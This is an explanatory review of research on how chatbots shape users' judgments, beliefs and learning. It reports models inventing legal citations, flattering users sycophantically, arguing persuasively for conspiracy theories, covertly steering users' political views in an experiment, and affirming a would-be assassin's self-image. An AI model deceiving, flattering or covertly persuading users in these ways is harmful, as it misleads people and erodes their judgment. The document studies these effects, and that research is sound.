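Participants in these studies usually had little to lose. Lawyers can lose their clients' cases and face fines, and they are trained to check citations. Yet many other lawyers have cited court decisions invented by a chatbot since the two in *Mata v. Avianca* did so. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about chatbot-invented material. By the end of 2025 it contained about 712 decisions, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Less than a year later it had more than 2,000, according to Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed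 lawyers.

Specialist tools and seniority don't fully protect against this. Some entries in Charlotin's database involve legal research products such as CoCounsel. In April 2026, a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that lawyers have kept filing invented citations despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

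We can't calculate an error rate from these cases because the database includes only those that a court noticed and discussed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. The number of decisions may also be rising because more lawyers use AI and judges are watching for invented cases. Hicks cites a survey from summer 2026 in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work.

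The cases do show that some professionals skip even a quick check. Subtler errors are harder to catch. Hicks describes a test in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to concede, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A database of invented citations would contain few errors like these, since a brief can make them while citing only real cases.

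### What helps, and at what cost?

One remedy is for models to say how sure they are. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", and readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording. They then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model whose wording always does. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

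But their own answers were no more accurate. A warning shows people where they need help, and most of these participants had no better source. In everyday life, the woman could respond to "I am not sure" by opening the leaflet. Warnings will also make people doubt some right answers, and they work only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are, on average, overconfident.

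Incentives helped more when people also learned whether each answer was right. In Shaw and Nave's third study, payment and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. People also followed right advice more often (92% of the time, up from 88%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all advice. The study combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Payment alone had more modest effects in the film experiments. Feedback is harder to provide than payment because someone must already know the right answer, and nobody knows it for a choice like the operation.

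It is harder to say how much people gain from seeing sources, because Steyvers and colleagues told participants who saw trivia questions not to look up the answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone consulted other sources. Fan and colleagues' results on research questions suggest that checking only that each source exists would miss most of the problems. The Free Law Project's free Citation Lookup tool checks whether a cited court case exists and shows where to read it.

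Asking the same question again can expose errors that a model makes only sometimes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, and each try is independent. Asking twice gives a 50% chance of seeing both answers, and asking three times gives a 75% chance, because all three match only when they are all right (12.5%) or all wrong (12.5%). This takes little more than a few minutes, but it won't reveal errors that the model makes every time, and a user who sees two different answers still has to find out which is right, if either is.

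Another remedy is to write down your own answer before you look at the model's. None of these experiments required people to do so, but Shaw and Nave's first study allows a rough estimate of the most they could have gained. People working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles. Suppose that everyone who got a puzzle wrong gave the tempting answer, and that the assistant was right half the time. The four possible outcomes would then be:

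- Both are right on 23% of puzzles.
- Only the person is right on 23%.
- Only the assistant is right on 27%.
- Both give the same wrong answer on 27%.

People would disagree with the assistant on half of the puzzles. If they reconsidered those puzzles and always found the right answer, they would solve 73% of all the puzzles, compared with the 51% that people with access to the assistant actually solved. They could still get the other 27% wrong, because the assistant makes the same mistake they do and the agreement reassures them.

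Real gains would probably be smaller, because people don't always find the right answer on a second attempt. Committing to an answer may also make them stubborn. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, even when moving halfway would have made them more accurate. Answering first also takes effort, which people often use a chatbot to avoid. The woman has little reason to guess the dose, because she could look in the leaflet faster than she could guess. Answering first makes more sense for the operation, where she could write down what she thinks matters most to her father before a fluent answer suggests something else.

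## Do people's beliefs become more accurate after they consult a model?

People often already have a view when they ask a chatbot a question. Suppose a man is 60% confident in a false claim about vaccines. If talking to a model lowers his confidence to 40%, his belief has become more accurate. But if the same model could just as easily have argued him up to 80%, the drop shows only that the model is persuasive. He might also reach 80% without hearing any new argument, because the model agreed with him. Researchers have mostly studied these possibilities in separate experiments, and the results seem to conflict unless we consider which possibility each experiment could detect.

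### Looking up political facts

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of accuracy, conducted mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. The researchers asked 1,147 people in the UK how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

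On the topics they had researched, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The improvement was almost the same with chatbots as with search, though chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20. In the statistical model's units, research improved beliefs by 0.26, and chatbots differed from search by 0.02, with a plausible range of -0.09 to 0.13. The data are consistent with no difference between the tools, but also with a chatbot disadvantage about a third as large as the benefit of doing research.

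An American study had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey asked people to research crime rates or vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

In trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues also told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic. Neither instruction detectably changed how accurate people's beliefs became. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes from the whole project that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated.

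However, the trials with special instructions are weak evidence that persuasion and sycophancy are harmless. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so it may have pushed about as many people away from the truth as towards it, leaving average accuracy unchanged. The sycophantic version supported whatever each person already believed, which could have made well-informed people more accurate and misinformed people less so. The researchers measured extremism, but they counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, which leaves out anyone whose existing view hardened.

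### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. A version of GPT-4 then tried to change each person's mind by responding to those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and most of the change lasted for at least two months. Many researchers had thought that facts alone could hardly change such beliefs.

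*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,193 Americans, to find out why this worked. In the first, the researchers changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the dialogue.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Researchers warn people that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
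| Researchers present the chat as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI writes replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly less effective. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message that addressed the person's reasons by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, by 1.4. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on rapport or a long exchange.

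The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so it could have missed smaller influences. When the researchers combined data from three experiments, trust in AI made a modest difference, but even people with low trust changed their minds substantially. Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 81 to 66 out of 100 after the full dialogue. Of those who had started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side.

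Models have fewer facts to draw on when an event has only just happened. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested similar dialogues within two weeks of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about seven points compared with people who discussed something else, and by about six compared with people who read a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model used fewer factual arguments and more often urged people to wait for evidence.

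The effects on later beliefs were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had taken part in those dialogues were less suspicious about a second attempt. But the Kirk dialogues did not detectably change conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

Believing a conspiracy theory less doesn't always make people's beliefs more accurate, since some conspiracies are real. We can usually tell whether an old theory is true if investigators have examined it for decades, but nobody can check most claims in the days after a shooting. These experiments therefore show that people became more cautious, which the evidence probably justified, but not necessarily more accurate.

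### Can models argue just as well for falsehoods?

If facts change people's minds, we might hope that models would be better at arguing for true claims than for false ones, because true claims have more good evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

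| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | -12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | -12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | -11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 |

When the researchers' instructions allowed the models to lie, as in every row except the third, the models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. People also thought that GPT-4o gave them more new information and made stronger arguments when it promoted a theory. The International Panel on the Information Environment separately reviewed 24 trials and found that people often see false AI-written text as more credible than the truth, according to EU DisinfoLab's summary.

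When GPT-4o was told to be accurate, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and remained about as effective at debunking them. It failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in many of these it argued against the theory once it started to present accurate information. In the rest, it still raised belief somewhat, often by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which checking each claim separately wouldn't reveal. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even without the accuracy instruction, and belief fell by 14 points when the researchers told it to promote them.

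The experiments also showed some signs of an advantage for the truth. In the one with the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. When a model later corrected its own false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But they got this correction only because the researchers arranged it, and someone who gets a false claim from a chatbot at home may never see it corrected.

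### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Political opinions are often harder to classify as true or false than conspiracy theories, so studies of political persuasion usually measure only how much people's opinions change. The largest such study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with about 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The most effective methods led models to include more information in their replies, but where those methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

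A possible explanation is that a model made to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that using inaccurate claims is also unlikely to carry much penalty.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues by text with either a model or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, conversations with the debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 percentage points towards the position the debaters argued for. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

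The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted a model to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. How strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

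Hackenburg and colleagues therefore attribute the models' advantage to the amount of information they provide. This fits the finding of Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations make readers more confident without making them better judges. But in the conspiracy experiments, halving the length of the replies did not weaken the effect. The shorter replies still contained about two-thirds as many claims as the full-length ones, and someone who believes a theory for one or two specific reasons may need only a few relevant facts to doubt it.

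The changes in opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these experiments, people agreed to talk to someone or something that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary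 version, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. The open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader measure based on three questions, covert argument had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

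One reason is that the covert version had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was still only about a fifth as large as in the open version after the researchers adjusted for who had received an argument. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

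Timing probably also contributed to the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that much of it would have faded within months. Among people whose chats had offered an opportunity for covert persuasion in the day before the final survey, the covert version's effect was about three times as large as in the whole group. That comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that the gap between 1 and 21 points may exaggerate the difference in lasting influence.

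Users of the covert version were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Why models learn to agree

People tend to like chatbots that agree with them, so training on people's ratings can make a model sycophantic even if nobody intends it. Raters may only slightly prefer a reply that takes the user's side in a quarrel to one that points out what she did wrong, but training on many thousands of such comparisons can make the model strongly favor the user's side. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

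Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In one example from The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins. Reddit users said visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

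In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical version of a model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and they were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's replies higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues point out that if developers train on such ratings, they will reinforce the behaviour that caused the harm.

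Some of the difference between the two groups' views may have come from the critical version persuading people that they were wrong, so it doesn't show how much flattery alone changed people's views. We also can't be sure which group's beliefs were more accurate, since the model was given only one side of each conflict. But the sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, so its users had less information for judging whether they had been fair.

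The effects may extend beyond a single quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. The paper covers five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks.

### How agreement hardens a belief

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics such as gun control and abortion. After short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views, felt more certain of them, and rated themselves more highly on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers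 warn that people's preference for such chatbots could create AI "echo chambers".

Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them, but their views became more extreme and certain because it presented one-sided facts. So a chatbot that stopped paying compliments could still make people's views more extreme and certain.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses probability theory to show that even a perfectly logical person could be misled this way. Suppose you are trying to discover the rule behind some sequences of three numbers. You think the numbers must go up by two each time, but any increasing sequence fits the rule. Suppose also that your rule allows 20 sequences and the true rule allows 100, including those 20.

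If someone picks an example at random from the sequences that the true rule allows, any given sequence that goes up by two has a 1 in 20 chance of being picked if your rule is true and a 1 in 100 chance if the broad one is. Seeing it should multiply the odds in favour of your rule by five. If you start with even odds, three such examples bring them to 125 to 1, and you should be more than 99% confident. This reasoning is correct if the examples really are random, and it would rarely mislead you, because three random examples from the broad rule would all go up by two less than 1% of the time. But a chatbot that chooses examples to match your guess will always give you ones that go up by two, whichever rule is true. Its examples are not evidence for either rule, but if you treat them as random, you become nearly certain of your rule even when it is wrong.

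The paper also reports an experiment in which 557 people did a task of this type with different versions of a chatbot. An ordinary version hindered people's discovery of the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as a version told to be sycophantic. People who got unbiased examples discovered the rule five times as often.

### Building a false belief together

The philosopher Lucy Osler applies a similar concern to delusions in *Hallucinating with AI* (2026). People usually say that a chatbot hallucinates *at* a user when it produces a falsehood that the user may believe. Osler argues that the two can also hallucinate together. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, in which thinking can involve tools outside the head, such as a notebook that someone with a poor memory relies on. If the notebook contains a mistake, the person's memory is wrong too.

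A chatbot can introduce mistakes in the same way, but it can also develop the user's own mistakes. A notebook only stores a suspicion about the neighbours, whereas a chatbot may agree with it, suggest a motive and connect it to something the user mentioned last week. Osler thinks chatbots are especially seductive because they serve both as a tool for thinking and as something like another person. Other people's agreement normally helps us check whether a belief is sound, and a chatbot can seem to provide this check while only building on what the user has told it.

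One of Osler's examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. The case illustrates how a chatbot can affirm a dangerous story that someone tells about himself. We can't tell from it whether Chail would have acted differently without the chatbot, and Osler makes a philosophical argument without estimating how often this happens.

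Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people have developed delusions because of a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. But most of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in roughly one in 1,300. This is a measure of potential rather than confirmed harm, but more than a billion people use chatbots, so even a rare problem can affect many of them.

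### What decides whether beliefs improve?

The same model can inform or mislead depending on its instructions. GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to be accurate, and it could still debunk them. Users rarely see the instructions a company gives its chatbot, but they can add their own. Asking for the best evidence on both sides should help with the one-sided facts that Rathje and colleagues identified, although a model may still make a weak case for the side the user rejects.

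What the user wants also matters. In Luettgau and colleagues' trials, people set out to research a topic, and their beliefs became more accurate. People who describe a quarrel may want reassurance more than information, and they tend to prefer a chatbot that reassures them. Most everyday political use seems closer to research or paperwork than to debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations. This may be one reason there were so few opportunities for covert persuasion in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

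How much even an honest model can help depends on the topic. A model can draw on decades of investigation to answer questions about the moon landings, but it has little evidence about a shooting that happened yesterday, and on a family argument it has only what one person chose to type. If a woman and her brother disagree about their father's operation, the model has only her understanding of her brother's reasons, even if she doesn't say which side she is on.

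## What happens to understanding and skill when a model does the work?

The woman can know the maximum dose of paracetamol without understanding it well enough to realise that the cold remedy in the cupboard counts towards that limit. A chatbot's correct answer may give her that understanding or only the number, depending on what she takes in while getting it.

Some studies of what people learn with a model measure *aided performance* (how well people do while the model is helping them), *unaided performance* (how well they do without it, usually afterwards), or both. Other studies ask people how hard they thought or how much they learned. A model can raise aided performance while lowering unaided performance, so a claim that AI makes students better or worse means little until we know which one the researchers measured.

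### Why effort might help

Some obstacles slow people down while they study but help them remember later. Psychologists call these *desirable difficulties*, a term Barcaui uses in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*. Examples include trying to recall a fact before looking it up and working out an answer instead of recognising it. Someone who searches the web also has to compare pages, notice contradictions and combine the information. A finished answer from a chatbot removes most of this work.

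Some of the effort in studying a subject teaches nothing about it, such as closing pop-up adverts while reading about the liver. People disagree about which parts of the work build understanding, and whether those who skip these parts use the time for anything better.

### The case for handing work over

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. The king may have been right about memory, but few people would give up writing to improve theirs.

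In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down what he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another character, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. On this view, testing people without their chatbot is like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that his memory is bad.

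A chatbot doesn't fit this argument as well as a notebook does. Otto accepted the entries as true before he wrote them down, and he now trusts them automatically. A chatbot's user often hasn't seen the answer before, and people who trust such answers automatically tend to adopt the wrong ones too.

Calculators are a more practical precedent. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews half a century of research on calculator use in schools. Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, found no general loss of mathematical skill. Pupils who practised with calculators and took tests without them gained little but didn't fall behind. Those who also used calculators in the tests did consistently better.

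Voinea and her co-authors still think language models are riskier than calculators. To split a restaurant bill with a calculator, you have to decide which numbers to add and what to divide by. A model can make those decisions too, then explain the result in prose that looks complete. The answer may be wrong even if you asked the question properly, so you have more to check, but the explanation makes checking seem less necessary.

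Another problem with the case for offloading is that, if models will always be available, someone who learned algebra without one can still use one later. A fair test would therefore let people who learned with a model and people who learned without one both use it at the end, and compare how well they do. The experiments below don't do this. But unaided skill matters even to someone who always has a model, because they may need it to notice the model's mistakes.

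### Better with a model, worse without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, which took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils were randomly assigned to practise maths with a plain chatbot, with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, or without AI. After practising in four 90-minute sessions, all of them took a test without help. The scores in the table come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

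*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write all the code. The quiz averages come from Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave participants fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 11 or 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three.

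| Experiment | While AI was available | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | 48% more practice problems right | 17% lower scores than pupils who never had AI |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | 127% more practice problems right | About the same scores |
| Shen and Tamkin | No significant time saved | 50% on a quiz, against 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | More problems solved | 57% solved, against 73% |
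| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% |

Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, we can be fairly confident that access to AI caused these differences. But we should trust the second fractions experiment more than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. When the researchers used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, the gap shrank from 16 points to 6.

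Liu and colleagues also argue that AI makes people give up more easily. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, while the others skipped 11%. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody earned more for right answers, so some participants may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. The researchers report similar harm in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

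The programmers who used the assistant fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors in code. Those without it had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. Programmers also need to be able to find errors to check code that a model has written.

All these tests came soon after people used AI, but Barcaui waited 45 days before giving students a surprise test. The study had randomly assigned 120 business students, half to study with ChatGPT and half with traditional methods. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the other group 68.5%. However, the reported statistics imply that only about 85 students took the test. If different kinds of students dropped out of each group, the comparison is less reliable than random assignment would normally make it.

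### Knowing the facts but having less to say

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested understanding through the advice people gave. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people learned about a topic from either a model's summary or web links. Those who used a model gained shallower knowledge, even when both sources contained the same core facts. The advice they wrote for a friend was shorter and contained fewer facts. In one experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had done their research found the advice from model users less helpful and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

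This seems to conflict with Luettgau and colleagues' finding that chatbots and search engines improved people's political beliefs equally. But their participants rated statements they were shown, whereas writing advice requires people to recall what matters and organise it themselves. The woman might recognise "cold remedies can contain paracetamol" as true without thinking of it when she explains the medicines to her brother.

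The advice may also partly reflect how hard participants tried. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, their pay didn't depend on how good their advice was. People may try harder to learn and write when a real friend will act on what they say.

### Trials in which AI improved learning

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later it was still 5.1 points ahead.

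Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating, which was more common among students who had been allowed AI, could explain about a third of the first gain. They also point out that both groups spent about the same time learning. Students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching, as defenders of offloading would predict. Outside a laboratory, many students would use AI to finish early instead.

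Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a typical class to about the 57th percentile. Results varied widely. Learners often learned less where AI could do the practice for them, and more where it was used as a coach.

The largest recent trial tested AI tools that teachers had designed for their own courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which waited a term. The tools included tutors that asked questions, practice problems, and role-play with simulated people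 or organisations. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish experiment.

Exam scores, typically from supervised exams on paper, rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers analysed whole classes, and by 0.32 when they analysed individual students. The smaller figure would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, though the data are consistent with anything from almost no gain to a gain twice as large. Attendance, homework and course ratings did not detectably change.

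We can't tell from the trial which tools worked or how much of the gain came from AI. Teachers who got the tools also rethought their courses with technical support, and some of that might have helped without any AI. Still, the trial ran for whole terms in real courses and ended in exams without AI, so it is better evidence about well-designed teaching tools than any of the short experiments.

A model can also teach well with very little design. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Handshake AI, gave 2,383 people either an hour of tutoring by a model or a human, or unrelated videos to watch. Everyone took practice versions of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, before and after. People with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra right answers out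 of 27. The difference between AI and human tutors was about half a percentage point. On the verbal questions alone, the data weren't enough to show that AI and human tutors were equally good.

The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents per session, while a human tutor cost $75. But the trial compared tutoring with no studying, so we don't know whether an hour with a textbook would have helped as much. The second test also came straight after the lesson.

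*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reviews trials in health education. In 12 trials of personalised learning aids built on language models, the average gain in knowledge was 0.53 standard deviations. But the results varied so much that the predicted range for a new trial runs from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

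### Asking for answers or asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. The four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored only 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average for people who had no AI. Two others let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they also did well. These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that what people do after getting an answer may matter as much as whether they ask for it.

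Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. Of the people who had AI, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI (77%).

It isn't clear that asking for hints protects people's skills, because the people who asked for them may have been more determined to begin with. People who had access to AI and chose not to use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had the choice. Both groups had practised alone, so the AI can't easily explain the gap. The people who chose not to use it were probably more able or more determined, even though an easy test at the start hadn't shown a clear difference.

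The same doubt applies to Contractor and Reyes's comparison of students who used AI to explain concepts with students who had it do the work. The first group kept more of its gains a week later, but the difference in test scores was small and uncertain. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. It links signs of AI-assisted practice to slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those connected to elite competitions. Strong programmers may use AI more wisely, or they may improve quickly however they practise.

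Experiments that randomly assign the type of help avoid this problem. In Turkey, the plain chatbot lowered later test scores, but the version that gave only hints didn't. A chess study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* kept the AI the same and changed only who controlled it. More than 200 students trained for three months with a program that gave automatic tips at important moments. Half could also ask it for the best move whenever they liked. That half improved by 30% and the others by 64%, and a gap remained weeks after training ended.

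At first, the students rarely asked for moves, but by the end they asked every three or four moves. In interviews, they said they knew this was bad for their chess. Advice to use AI sensibly may therefore be less effective than a tool that makes people wait or try first. Most teachers in Li and colleagues' trial required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, although the trial can't isolate the effect of that requirement.

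The woman could do something similar by asking the chatbot why paracetamol has a daily limit, then working out which medicines in the cupboard count towards it before she asks for a list. But if she only needs to know the dose once, the leaflet is enough.

### Brain activity and what people say about themselves

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues, attracted a great deal of attention in 2025 because it measured brain activity, using electrical signals recorded from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called this "cognitive debt" and reported that some of it persisted when people later wrote unaided.

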